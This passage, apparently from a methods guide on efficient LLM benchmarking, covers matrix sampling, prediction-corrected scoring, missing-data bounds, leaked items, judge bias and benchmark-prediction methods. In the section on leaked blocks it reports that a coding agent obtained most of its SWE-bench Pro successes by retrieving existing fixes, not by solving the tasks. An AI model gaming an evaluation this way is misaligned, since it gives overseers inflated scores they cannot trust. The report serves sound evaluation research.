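The gain was largest for short forms. When targets ran 10% to 20% of the items, the intervals for single scores were over 20% narrower on average, and over 30% narrower on Attributed QA. On average, using predictions with 45% of the data gave the same precision as using 60% of the data without them.

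These figures all correspond to a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and real scores, by the formula for FIML with one reference model. At that correlation, a lab that runs 2,000 of 10,000 items gets the precision of running about 3,140. This equivalence holds for both fixed-battery and generalized accuracy, though Fisch and colleagues compute their intervals for generalized accuracy. For the fixed battery, the standard error would fall from 0.92 points to 0.68.

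A lab testing a new flagship model may gain less than these results suggest. In three of the datasets, the targets and reference models came from the same collection of systems, without separating old from new. AlpacaEval is a more realistic test because all 204 reference models were older than the targets. Its gain was 11.5%, slightly below the average. The MMLU targets were open models with at most 65 billion parameters, far from the current frontier.

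#### Completion without the correction

Fisch and colleagues also tried low-rank completion alone, treating the predicted scores as real. Its intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Its squared error was consistently higher than CollabEval's and sometimes higher than that of the plain average, which ignores the predictions.

Two other methods also had larger errors than CollabEval. One predicted each item's score as the reference models' average on that item, then applied the correction, without using low-rank completion. The other, Anchor Points, runs the target model only on a small set of items chosen to represent the rest. It did well on some datasets with larger sets of items, but its results varied widely between datasets.

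#### Which reference models to use

Fisch and colleagues compared three ways to choose the reference models when half the items were run: the highest-scoring models, the lowest-scoring models and a random selection. Random selection worked best by a small margin. The lowest-scoring models helped least but still gave narrower intervals than using no predictions.

Larger sets of reference models gave more precise scores, but even very small sets helped. The share of intervals that contained the true value barely changed with the size of the set, because the correction protects against bad predictions whatever their source.

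#### The same items or different items

Giving the target models the same items made estimates of the differences between them more precise and barely affected their individual scores. Drawing items separately for each target gives the algorithm data from more of the table, which could help when there are few reference models, but the experiments showed no such benefit overall.

For differences between two targets, plain percentages on shared items were already competitive, and CollabEval improved on them. Its intervals were on average over 30% narrower than those from plain percentages on separately drawn items, with the largest gains on translation and Attributed QA. Part of that reduction probably comes from sharing the items rather than from the predictions.

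The best *λ* for a difference is not always the best for each score, especially when the targets share items, so Fisch and colleagues calculate a separate pair of weights for each comparison.

### How the correction compares with FIML

With one reference model, the tuned correction is the same calculation as FIML. FIML needs no separate correction step because a regression line with an intercept, fitted to the target's own answers, has errors that average exactly zero on the form. The 1PL has the same property when the lab uses the maximum likelihood ability. The 2PL, ridge regression on earlier models and low-rank completion generally don't, so their predictions can be too high or too low on average even on items that the target has run. Subtracting the average error makes any of these three methods unbiased, as long as the lab drew the items at random and cross-fitted the predictor.

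The methods differ more when there are many reference models. FIML estimates a slope for each one, which is unworkable with ten reference models and 13 tasks. CollabEval combines the reference models into one prediction per item, then estimates a single slope. The prediction can also use nonlinear relationships or information such as the question's text, which a model based on the normal distribution cannot use.

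FIML has an advantage over CollabEval when a lab has no reference models. If 14 new models answer different forms, FIML can use the other 13 models' scores to estimate how easy each model's items were. CollabEval leaves out all the target models' scores on an item when it makes the predictions for its correction, so those predictions have to come from the reference models.

FIML can also allow for gaps that depend on other observed scores, if its model of how the scores are related is right. Such gaps bias the basic correction, because the average error on the items run no longer matches the average error on the battery. If the lab knows each item's chance of selection, it can remove this bias by weighting each error by the inverse of that chance, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses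 a correction of this kind to estimate accuracy on a fixed battery while choosing each new item based on the answers so far.

Related items need the same care here as with FIML. Fisch and colleagues assume that prompts are drawn independently, so on a reading test with many questions per passage, the lab has to add up the prediction errors within each passage before calculating the variance. It should also keep all the questions about a passage in one group during cross-fitting, so that the predictor never trains on one question about a passage and then predicts another.

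## Finding out whether the gaps have biased the scores

All the scoring methods above rely on a random draw to decide which scores are missing, but the draw controls only the gaps the lab planned. Other gaps appear once the runs begin. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) excluded roughly 27% of all trials from its analysis of failures on Terminal-Bench because the test infrastructure had broken down.

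### How items go missing during a run

On Terminal-Bench, over half of the failed trials timed out, meaning the model reached its time limit before finishing the task. The share ranged from 18% for models running in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for those running in Claude Code.

Limits on answer length have a similar effect. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined mathematics solutions written by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The limit had cut off 8.6% of the solutions in one part of the data, and excluding these raised the model's accuracy from 62.9% to 68.8%. Tripling the limit still left 37% of the cut-off problems unfinished.

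Some providers run safety classifiers that can stop a model mid-task. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents speed up scientific programs. Classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks because of cybersecurity or biology content. The model scored 59.4% with those runs counted as failures and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. In one of their simulations, Qu and colleagues treat safety refusals, like slow connections and rate limits, as gaps that are missing completely at random (MCAR), which is hard to defend when refusals depend on the topic of the task.

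Tools crash, and so do the services labs use to reach a model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports tests of the same open models through several providers. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, some rejected requests over a rate limit, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised.

Grading can fail too. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that AI judges failed to label 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs, and that smaller judges failed more often. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the missing grades were concentrated in particular judges and criteria and, for one judge, in longer prompts. Rerunning the judges at temperature 0 left the same gaps because they gave the same unusable output. A lab should send these ungraded items to another judge or to a person.

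A lab may stop a run because it has become too expensive, or drop the most expensive items. If it drops the same items for every model before the first run, comparisons stay fair, but the score covers only the cheaper items. If money may run out partway, the lab should run the items in random order, so that the ones it reaches are still a random sample. It should also let every task it has started finish, because otherwise the completed tasks will include too many quick ones.

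### How far the gaps could move a score

Suppose a lab assigns a model 2,000 of a battery's 10,000 items. The model solves 1,400, gets 500 wrong and times out on 100. If the lab drops the timeouts, the score is 1,400/1,900, or 73.7%. If it counts them as failures, the score is 70%. The 3.7-point difference is four times the sampling error of 0.92 points. Assigning more items would not reduce the difference if the model kept timing out on 5% of them.

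The lab can put bounds on the score without assuming anything about the lost items. The score is 70% if the model would have got all 100 wrong and 75% if it would have got them all right. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of items lost. Adding sampling error at both ends gives a 95% interval from 68.2% to 76.7%. When a lab compares two models, the shares they lost add together. If one model lost 5% of its items and the other lost 1%, the bounds on the difference between their scores are 6 points apart before sampling error is added.

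Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500. In the *Accelerate Bench* case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 67.4%. To catch up, Opus 5.5 would have had to cut running time by an average of 85% on the three tasks where the classifiers stopped it. That is possible but unlikely, since it averaged 65.6% on the other tasks.

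FIML with a reference model removes only part of the bias. Suppose the reference model solved 61% of the items that the target completed but only 30% of those the target timed out on. Suppose also that the target solves 95% of the items the reference solves and 40% of the rest. FIML then estimates that the target would have solved 56.5% of the timed-out items, which gives it a score of 72.8% on the form. If the timeouts were really failures, this correction removes less than a quarter of the bias.

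Rerunning a random sample of the lost items works better when an outage rather than the model caused the loss. If the lab reruns 30 of 100 lost items and the model solves six, it would probably solve about 20 of the 100. The score is then 71.0%, and uncertainty about the lost items contributes a standard error of 0.3 points.

### When a timeout is simply a failure

A timeout should count as a failure if the time limit is part of what the lab wants to measure, or if a user in the same position would also have got no answer. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, sets limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds and marks any run that goes over its limit as a timeout, even if the agent has produced a submission.

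*SpecPath* (2026), another test of coding agents, handles failed runs in a way that other labs could copy. It first checks whether the provider, the test software or the grader was at fault. Runs that hit a provider's limits get up to three tries with the same budget. It leaves any remaining external faults out of the score and reports them separately, but counts timeouts and empty answers as failures. Liu and colleagues also rerun tasks after infrastructure failures, and they decide in advance which new run will replace the old one so that nobody can choose the better result.

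Buchanan and colleagues graded whatever the agent had left behind in timed-out trials, and 11.8% of those trials passed. If the timed-out trials of the model in the example passed at that rate, the model would score 70.6%.

Counting timeouts as failures makes the score depend on the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench in OpenAI's Codex software than in a simpler program, Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit to 32 times the original. A lab should publish the limit with the score, and treat a timeout caused by a slow provider as an outage.

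Software does not always record timeouts correctly. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) lists two signs of a timeout in the logs: a running time within about 5% of the limit, and a final message that breaks off mid-action.

A lab should count a refusal as a failure when it is judging a product as customers will use it. If the lab wants to know what the underlying model can do, it should treat the refusal as a missing score and report bounds on the model's overall score.

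### Checking whether the gaps are random

The lab should first check the completion rate of each form. In the seven-block design described earlier, block D is on forms 1, 3 and 4. If models on those three forms complete 90% of their items and models on the other forms complete 98%, something in block D has probably broken. The lab should repair the block and rerun it for every model that was given it.

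Reference models provide a more sensitive check. In the FIML example, the reference model solved 61% of the completed items and 30% of the 100 lost ones. If the gaps were random, its score on the lost items would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a 31-point difference rules out chance.

Kearns (2026) made a similar check across models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Of 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, 181 had incomplete results. Kearns found no relationship between the gaps and the models' size, release date or overall performance, and then dropped the 181. The check makes dropping them reasonable but can't prove it was harmless, because the missing scores might still differ from the observed ones in ways that none of those variables predict.

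Gaps often come in groups. If one software environment breaks, the lab loses every task that uses it, so 100 missing scores may come from a single failure. The lab should therefore count lost families of related items as well as lost items. If the standard error is much larger when calculated by family, the items are not independent and the lab should use the larger figure.

Small differences between runs may be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose, and its standard deviation was over 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Two full runs of the same agent would therefore differ by more than 4 points at least one time in 20.

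### Choosing items by earlier answers

An adaptive test chooses each item using the model's answers so far. The gaps depend only on observed answers, so a likelihood-based analysis can ignore the selection rule, just as it can when a lab chooses items by reference models' scores. This requires that the analysis include every answer the rule used and that the statistical model be correct.

A raw average has no such protection. Suppose a model solves 90% of the easy half of a battery and 50% of the hard half, so its accuracy on the whole battery is 70%. An adaptive test that moves on to harder items after each success might give it four hard items for every easy one, and the model's raw score would then be 58%. An item response model with the right difficulties would correct this, as would scoring each half separately and averaging the two scores.

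In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) simulated tournaments between 30 models. Some tournaments had uneven schedules, such as the Swiss system, which pairs models with similar records. With several of these schedules, rankings by raw win rate stopped improving well short of the true ranking, however many comparisons there were, while rankings from a fitted statistical model came closer. The statistical model also corrected for biased judges, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the gain came from allowing for the schedule.

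A lab that decides when to stop testing by looking at the score can bias the result, even though ignoring the selection rule is safe for finding the best-fitting value. Suppose the lab runs 100 items, stops if the model gets at least 75 right, and otherwise runs another 100. For a model with 70% accuracy, the final score will be about 0.6 percentage points too high on average. Fixing the number of items in advance avoids this bias.

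### Scores that developers chose to publish

Gaps in published score tables are a worse problem because developers can hold back results they dislike, and some models are never tested on benchmarks where people expect them to do badly, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes. A likelihood based only on the observed scores can't correct for these gaps.

Even honest measurements become misleading when a developer chooses which ones to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, their measured differences have a standard error of 2 points, and one developer publishes only the benchmarks on which its model is ahead. The published lead will average 1.6 points. A lab can detect this bias by running a random sample of the unpublished model-benchmark combinations and comparing the results with the published ones. It should keep published scores out of the response matrix unless it can rerun the evaluations.

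### A block that has leaked

Random assignment does not prevent answers from leaking into a model's training data. In the seven-block design, suppose a model can solve 70% of each block but gets 95% on block B because it has seen the answers. It scores 78.3% if its form contains B and 70% if not. Averaged over all possible forms, its score is 73.6%, which equals its accuracy on the full battery but overstates the 70% that the lab wants to measure.

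The lab can detect the leak by computing a residual for each block, which is the model's actual score on that block minus the score predicted from its other blocks, after allowing for difficulty. With about 1,430 unrelated items in each block, a residual has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If a quarter of the items in B had leaked and the model solved all of them, the residual would be about 7.5 points. For 14 models with three blocks each, the lab makes 42 checks and will see a few large residuals by chance, so it should investigate only those above about 5 points.

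The remedy is to leave the leaked block out for every model in the comparison. The remaining items are still a random sample of the rest of the battery, though a smaller one. Detecting a leak of the whole benchmark requires new items, because the residuals can't reveal it.

Agents can also find answers while they work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. In 63% of them, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may have come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet. But the gap between the two models also grew from 12 to 19 points, so a leak can distort a comparison even when both models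 benefit. Reading a sample of transcripts is the best check, since this kind of leak can affect every block.

### Changes during the campaign

A testing campaign can last weeks, and the model may change in that time. GPT-4's accuracy on some tasks fell from 84% to 51% within three months, according to a study that Stanford AIMS Lab cites. Tasks change as well. Twelve of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks had drifted since release because they relied on outside software, services or web pages.

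Repairing a benchmark can change its scores substantially. Buchanan and colleagues revised 28 Terminal-Bench tasks and tested 19 agents on both versions. Some agents' scores changed by as much as 12 points. The average success rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80% after its test was repaired. On another task it fell from 53% to 37% because the old test had accepted wrong answers. Scores from before and after such a repair do not belong in the same response matrix.

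If the lab runs one form after another, a change in the model, the software or the judge halfway through will look like a difference between forms. Running the combinations of model and item in random order spreads the effect of the change over all the models. The lab should also fix the versions of all three wherever it can, and save every answer so that, if the judge changes, the lab can regrade all the answers with one version without rerunning the models.

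The lab can rerun a fixed set of items every week to detect a change, but this check is not very sensitive. If 15% of right-or-wrong results flip by chance between two runs, the change in the score on 200 items has a standard error of 2.7 points, so only shifts of more than about 5 points can be distinguished from chance.

Judges differ from one another even when none of them changes. In data from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, Katoch and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even contest into a 60–40 one. The researchers recommend adding the judge to the item response model. For right-or-wrong grades, the log-odds of a pass become

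*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ − *α*ᵣ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *δ*ⱼ the item's difficulty and *α*ᵣ the severity of judge *r*. The lab can separate severity from ability only if different judges grade the same models, so it should assign answers to judges at random. To measure favouritism, it needs judges from several families. With only one, a favoured family looks just like a better one.

### Picking the top model from noisy scores

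Even if every score is unbiased, the highest one is probably too high, because the model that comes first is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If 14 models each have 70% accuracy and each answers its own random 2,000 of 10,000 items, the top score will be about 1.6 points too high on average. If they all answer the same 2,000 items and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is about 1.1 points, because they share part of the luck.

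Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 benchmarks. They drew tasks at random from each benchmark, with replacement, ranked the models again, and subtracted the new winner's score on the whole benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. The average difference over 5,000 draws, scaled to the size of the full benchmark, is the amount to subtract from the top score. Each draw contains fewer tasks than the benchmark (268 instead of 500, for example), because the standard method, which uses full-sized draws, is unreliable when models are nearly tied.

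The adjustments for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
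| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

The top tier contains the models whose plausible ranks overlap with the leader's. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for the first-placed model from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In simulations with known accuracies, it reduced the average amount by which the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error in a single simulated leaderboard fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes only the average effect of luck, and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than average. The correction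 also doesn't account for leaks, selective reporting or differences between repeated runs.

Accounting for tasks that came from the same software project barely changed the result on SWE-bench Verified. Xu and colleagues define the method for complete tables, but a lab whose models answered different forms could resample the items with their empty cells and rescore the models each time.

If a lab has unused items, it can more simply choose the winner on the first form, run that model on 1,000 new items and report the new score. That score has a standard error of about 1.4 points and no bias from the selection. A lead that disappears on the new items was probably luck. If the lab runs several finalists on the new items and reports the best score, some of the bias returns.

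## Testing the design against full administration and against other ways to save

If some AI models have already answered the whole battery, a lab can use their answers to check its design before relying on it. The lab hides most of the answers, scores the models from the rest and compares the results with the full scores. It can use the same test to compare matrix sampling with other ways to reduce testing, most of which predict a score from far fewer items.

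### The masking test

The test has five steps:

1. Divide the models in the complete table into reference models and targets.
2. Draw a form for each target by the planned rule, and hide the target's other answers.
3. Score the targets from the visible cells alone. Refit everything that depends on data, including item difficulties and regression slopes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws, say 1,000 times.
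5. Compare the estimates with the scores from the full table.

For each target, the lab subtracts the full score from each of the 1,000 estimates. The average of these errors is the bias. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and its square equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates between draws. The lab also counts how often the 95% interval contains the full score and how often the estimates rank two targets correctly, and it adds up the cost.

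Suppose each target has about 70% accuracy and answers 2,000 random items out of 10,000. Plain percentage correct should then give these results:

| Measure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Bias | 0 |
| RMSE | 0.92 points |
| 95% intervals that contain the full score | 95% |
| Right order for two models 2 points apart, separate forms | 94% |
| Right order for two models 2 points apart, same form, correlation 0.5 | 98.5% |
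| Cost, if all items cost the same | 20% of a full run |

The design makes percentage correct unbiased, so a bias in the test would point to a mistake in the draw or the weights. The figures apply to fixed-battery accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider and should contain the full score about 97% of the time with 2,000 items and over 99% with 5,000.

The lab needs both bias and RMSE because a method's estimates can vary little between draws and still be wrong on average. If the estimates vary by only 0.5 points between draws but average 2 points too high, the RMSE is 2.1 points. Intervals based on the 0.5-point variation would contain the full score only 2% of the time.

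Cheng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 16 model configurations. Each configuration's full score was its average over 880 LiveCodeBench tasks, with five recorded outcomes per task. For every configuration and budget, they repeated the sampling 1,000 times and recorded the error, the width of the interval, whether the interval contained the full score, and the number of outputs used. They fixed the designs and budgets before looking at which outputs were correct.

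Recording several runs of each item makes the test more realistic. With only one run of each, the full score contains the same lucky and unlucky runs as the sample, so the test understates the error. If a third of the variance comes from differences between runs, the test would give an error of 0.92 points when the true figure is 0.95.

The test also doesn't account for timeouts, crashes and refusals unless the lab deletes cells in the pattern it expects those failures to produce. A design can therefore pass the test and still give biased scores when real runs fail.

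### Which models to hold out

If the lab picks its targets at random, an earlier version of a target may stay among the reference models and make prediction look easier than it will be. The lab should hold out whole families of models. It should also hold out the newest models and use only earlier releases as references for them. Helm and colleagues leave out every model from the target's developer. The five validation models in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) come from families absent from its reference models.

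When predicting a target model's benchmark scores, having reference models with similar scores may matter more than having ones from the same developer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions became significantly worse when they removed models whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target's. Removing all other models from the same developer had no significant effect at their threshold. In a separate test on the newest third of their models, reference models from the middle third gave better predictions than those from the oldest third. A lab should therefore report how closely the nearest remaining reference model resembles each target.

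The method's settings must be chosen without using the held-out models. Wu and colleagues tuned their own method on earlier models only, but gave the rival methods whichever settings worked best on the held-out models. This favours the rivals, so any advantage that remains for their own method is more convincing.

Repeating the draw 1,000 times on five held-out models gives a precise estimate of the bias for each one, but the lab still has only five cases, or fewer if some models are related, from which to judge how well the method will work on the next model. The lab should also look at each model's results separately, because an average can hide poor results for one model. If the intervals contain the full score 99% of the time for nine ordinary models and 59% of the time for the newest one, the average is still 95%.

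### When to reject the design

The lab should set its limits before it sees the results. Reasonable grounds for rejection would be:

- The bias for any held-out model is more than a quarter of its standard error. A bias of that size lowers the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 94%, but a bias of one full standard error lowers it to 83%.
- The 95% intervals contain the full score less than 93% of the time for any held-out model. With 1,000 repetitions, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a result below 93% is unlikely to be bad luck.
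- Two models come out in the wrong order more than 5% of the time when they differ by the smallest amount the lab would act on. If that amount is 2 points, the design in the table passes only when both models get the same form.
- The reference models cost more than the design saves. Running ten of them on all 10,000 items takes 100,000 runs, and each target saves 8,000, so the lab needs 13 targets to recover the cost if it ran the reference models only for this purpose.

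If the design fails on bias or coverage, the problem is usually the scoring method rather than the random draw, and the lab can fall back on weighted percentage correct. It should also use weighted percentage correct if a more elaborate method doesn't have a lower RMSE on the same items. If the design ranks models in the wrong order or costs too much, the lab needs a different design.

A design that passes the test on current models may fail on later ones, so the lab can run the first model of each new generation on the whole battery and repeat the test with that model as a target.

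### Predicting a score from 50 items

The largest comparison of rival methods is *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), in which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Each method estimated a target model's accuracy on the full benchmark using only 50 of that model's answers, plus every answer from the earlier models. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

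In the first experiment, a random three quarters of the models served as earlier models and the rest as targets. In the second, the weaker half served as earlier models and the top 30% as targets, which is closer to what a lab faces when it tests a new flagship. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for six of the methods:

| Method | Random targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
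|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Representative items plus an item response model | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random items plus low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Random items plus a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With random targets, a simple method beat almost all the others. It draws 50 items at random and fits a ridge regression on the earlier models to predict the full benchmark score from the answers to those 50. Searching through 10,000 random sets for the best one reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Choosing items carefully therefore mattered much less than learning how the answers relate to the full score.

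With stronger targets, the same regression had almost three times the error of a plain average. It had been fitted to models that all scored lower, so it underestimated the stronger targets' scores. Increasing the number of items from 50 to 200 cut the plain average's error by more than half but the regression's by less than a fifth, because most of the regression's error was bias.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting, the one method with a correction, was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger targets. It applies the untuned correction from prediction-powered inference to predictions from a regression on the earlier models' answers. Zhang and colleagues fit the regression and compute the correction on the same 50 answers, so cross-fitting might improve the method. It beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the average gain was only 12.6% with 50 items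 and 2.3% with 200.

They also conclude that a plain average with twice as many items beats every other method, even for random targets. This holds for stronger targets, where the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 items had 4.0. But their own averages contradict it for random targets, where the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for regression on 50.

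Newer methods learn both which items to use and how to weight them. *SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict the full score from 20 to 100 items, called anchors. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the anchor that least influences the prediction error with the item whose results best track the remaining errors. On MMLU, the average error was 1.7 points with 20 anchors and 0.84 with 100. For a model with 70% accuracy, a lab would need about 1,900 random items to match the 0.84-point error. But SparseEval also learns from earlier models how the anchors relate to the full score, so a lab should run the stronger-target test before using it on a new flagship.

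### Choosing each item by the answers so far

Adaptive methods choose items separately for each model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) presents WILD, a dataset for testing these methods. It has results for 65 models on 109,564 items, from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. Every model answered every item in the same test software.

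The study tested how well a few answers on some tasks predict a model's accuracy on tasks it has never tried, which is a harder question than most studies ask. It fitted an item response model with one general ability and more specific ones. After each answer, the algorithm updates its estimates of the tested model's abilities and chooses the item that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. In each of 20 random splits, it learned from 55 models and predicted the accuracy of the other ten.

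The average error on 112 unseen tasks was below 7 points after 16 items and below 6 after 128, a small improvement for eight times as many items. Part of the remaining error comes from the measured accuracies used for comparison. Each is an average over just 128 held-out items, and chance alone can move such an average by about 3 points.

The saving in tokens is more striking. Items differ greatly in length, and GPT-4o uses 60 times as many tokens on a puzzle about faulty tables as on a multiple-choice question about world religions. When the algorithm chose items by their expected information divided by their expected number of tokens, it reached an error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Choosing the items expected to use the fewest tokens, without regard to information, worked much worse.

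Three features of the study limit how well its results apply to a new flagship model. Krumdick and colleagues held out models at random, so a held-out model's relatives and equally strong models could remain in the training set. The main analysis excludes reasoning models, although a small check on 16 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned at length. The dataset consists mainly of short questions, while the greatest savings would come from long agent tasks.

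Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, designed an adaptive test for following a model during training. They fitted a 2PL to results from 102 models. The test gives each checkpoint the items that provide the most information at its current ability, so early checkpoints get easy questions and later ones get hard ones. They tried it on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six open models. On MMLU, it gave a smoother training curve than random sampling and better predicted ranks on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth as many items. Both properties help in judging whether training is going well, but neither measures whether the percentage score is right.

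The same limit matters more in safety testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to six safety benchmarks and ranked ten held-out models in each of 70 to 100 random splits. Adaptive selection saved at least 80% of the items wherever it could reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark. But on one benchmark, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. A model with 95.7% safe answers gives unsafe answers 43 times as often as a model with 99.9%, and a ranking alone doesn't show how large that difference is.

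Another way to save is to stop testing as soon as the score is precise enough. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that ordinary intervals may not be valid if the evaluator keeps checking them and stops when the result looks good. If a lab checks a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points in a long run, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals built so that the chance of any of them missing is at most, say, 5%, which lets the lab stop at any time. These intervals are wider for the same number of items, though predictions based on earlier models can narrow them somewhat.

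### When models have answered different questions

Most of these methods need a common set of items that all the earlier models have answered. Helm and colleagues dropped this requirement by comparing the text of the answers as well as the scores. To compare two models, they take every pair made up of one answer from each and compute

similarity = ∑ *qr* / ∑ *q*,

where *q* measures how alike the two questions are and *r* how alike the two answers are. Pairs of answers to similar questions therefore count the most, and the two models need not share a single question. The method uses these similarities to place all the models on a map with eight dimensions. It then predicts a target's score from the five nearest models with known scores.

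They tested it on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, and on 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. Each model answered its own random questions. The table shows the average error in points on a 100-point scale, with one or eight questions per task:

| Method | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
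|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the questions answered | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Item response model | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Comparison of answers | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Weighted mix of the first and third methods | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

With one question per task, comparing answers cut the error by more than half. By eight questions on HELM, the plain average was more accurate than the prediction, because more data keeps improving the average but does not remove the prediction's bias. The mixture, with weights set by cross-validation, was the best method throughout.

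The item response model did badly on HELM because, without a common set of questions, it had too little data to estimate the items' difficulty. A lab that uses separate random forms without reference models could run into the same problem.

Comparing answers works only if the lab has kept the text of earlier answers. The prediction also can't exceed the best score among existing models, because it is an average of their scores. It will therefore be too low for a new model that sets a record, unless that model's own answers have enough weight in the mixture. Finally, the experiments removed answers uniformly at random, but real gaps in public data aren't uniformly random.

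### Predicting whole benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos skip entire benchmarks instead of items. Their method, BenchPress, uses the public table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks described earlier. It converts percentages to log-odds and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then models each score using an average for the model, an average for the benchmark and two factors that capture how particular models do on particular benchmarks. Using more than two factors made the predictions worse.

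When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. Running just five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, gave a median error of 3.93 points for the whole table. The researchers note that they chose these five using the same table they tested them on, so a new table might favour a different set and the error could be larger.

The stricter test predicted scores for 27 newly released models using data only from earlier models. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the prediction error because the known scores count as errors of zero. For a model with 25 published scores, ten of the errors are zero, so the median is the third smallest of the 15 errors on the predicted scores.

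BenchPress put 83.8% of model pairs in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs that were at least 5 points apart. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, and the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. A lab could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks whose predictions are less reliable.

BenchPress can attach a 90% conformal interval to each prediction, wide enough to have covered about 90% of earlier errors. The 90% coverage is guaranteed on average for models and benchmarks like those in the table, but the scores of a model with an unusual profile can fall outside their intervals much more often. The predictions also cannot be more consistent than the published scores they are based on, and differences in test software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

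### How the methods compare

| Method | What the lab saves | What it must assume | Valid intervals? | A new frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random form, weighted percentage correct | Most items: 80% with 2,000 of 10,000 | A random draw and few failed runs | Yes | Needs no change |
| Random form plus a correction, as in CollabEval | The same, or slightly more | The same, with predictions made from separate data | Yes, unless the form is very short | Stays unbiased but gains less |
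| Random items plus regression on earlier models | All but about 50 items | The new model resembles earlier ones | No | Average error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points |
| SparseEval | All but 20 to 100 items | The same | No | The same risk |
| Adaptive test with several abilities (Krumdick and colleagues) | All but 16 to 128 items, and most tokens | Item properties and links between tasks still hold | Only if the item response model is right | May need harder items |
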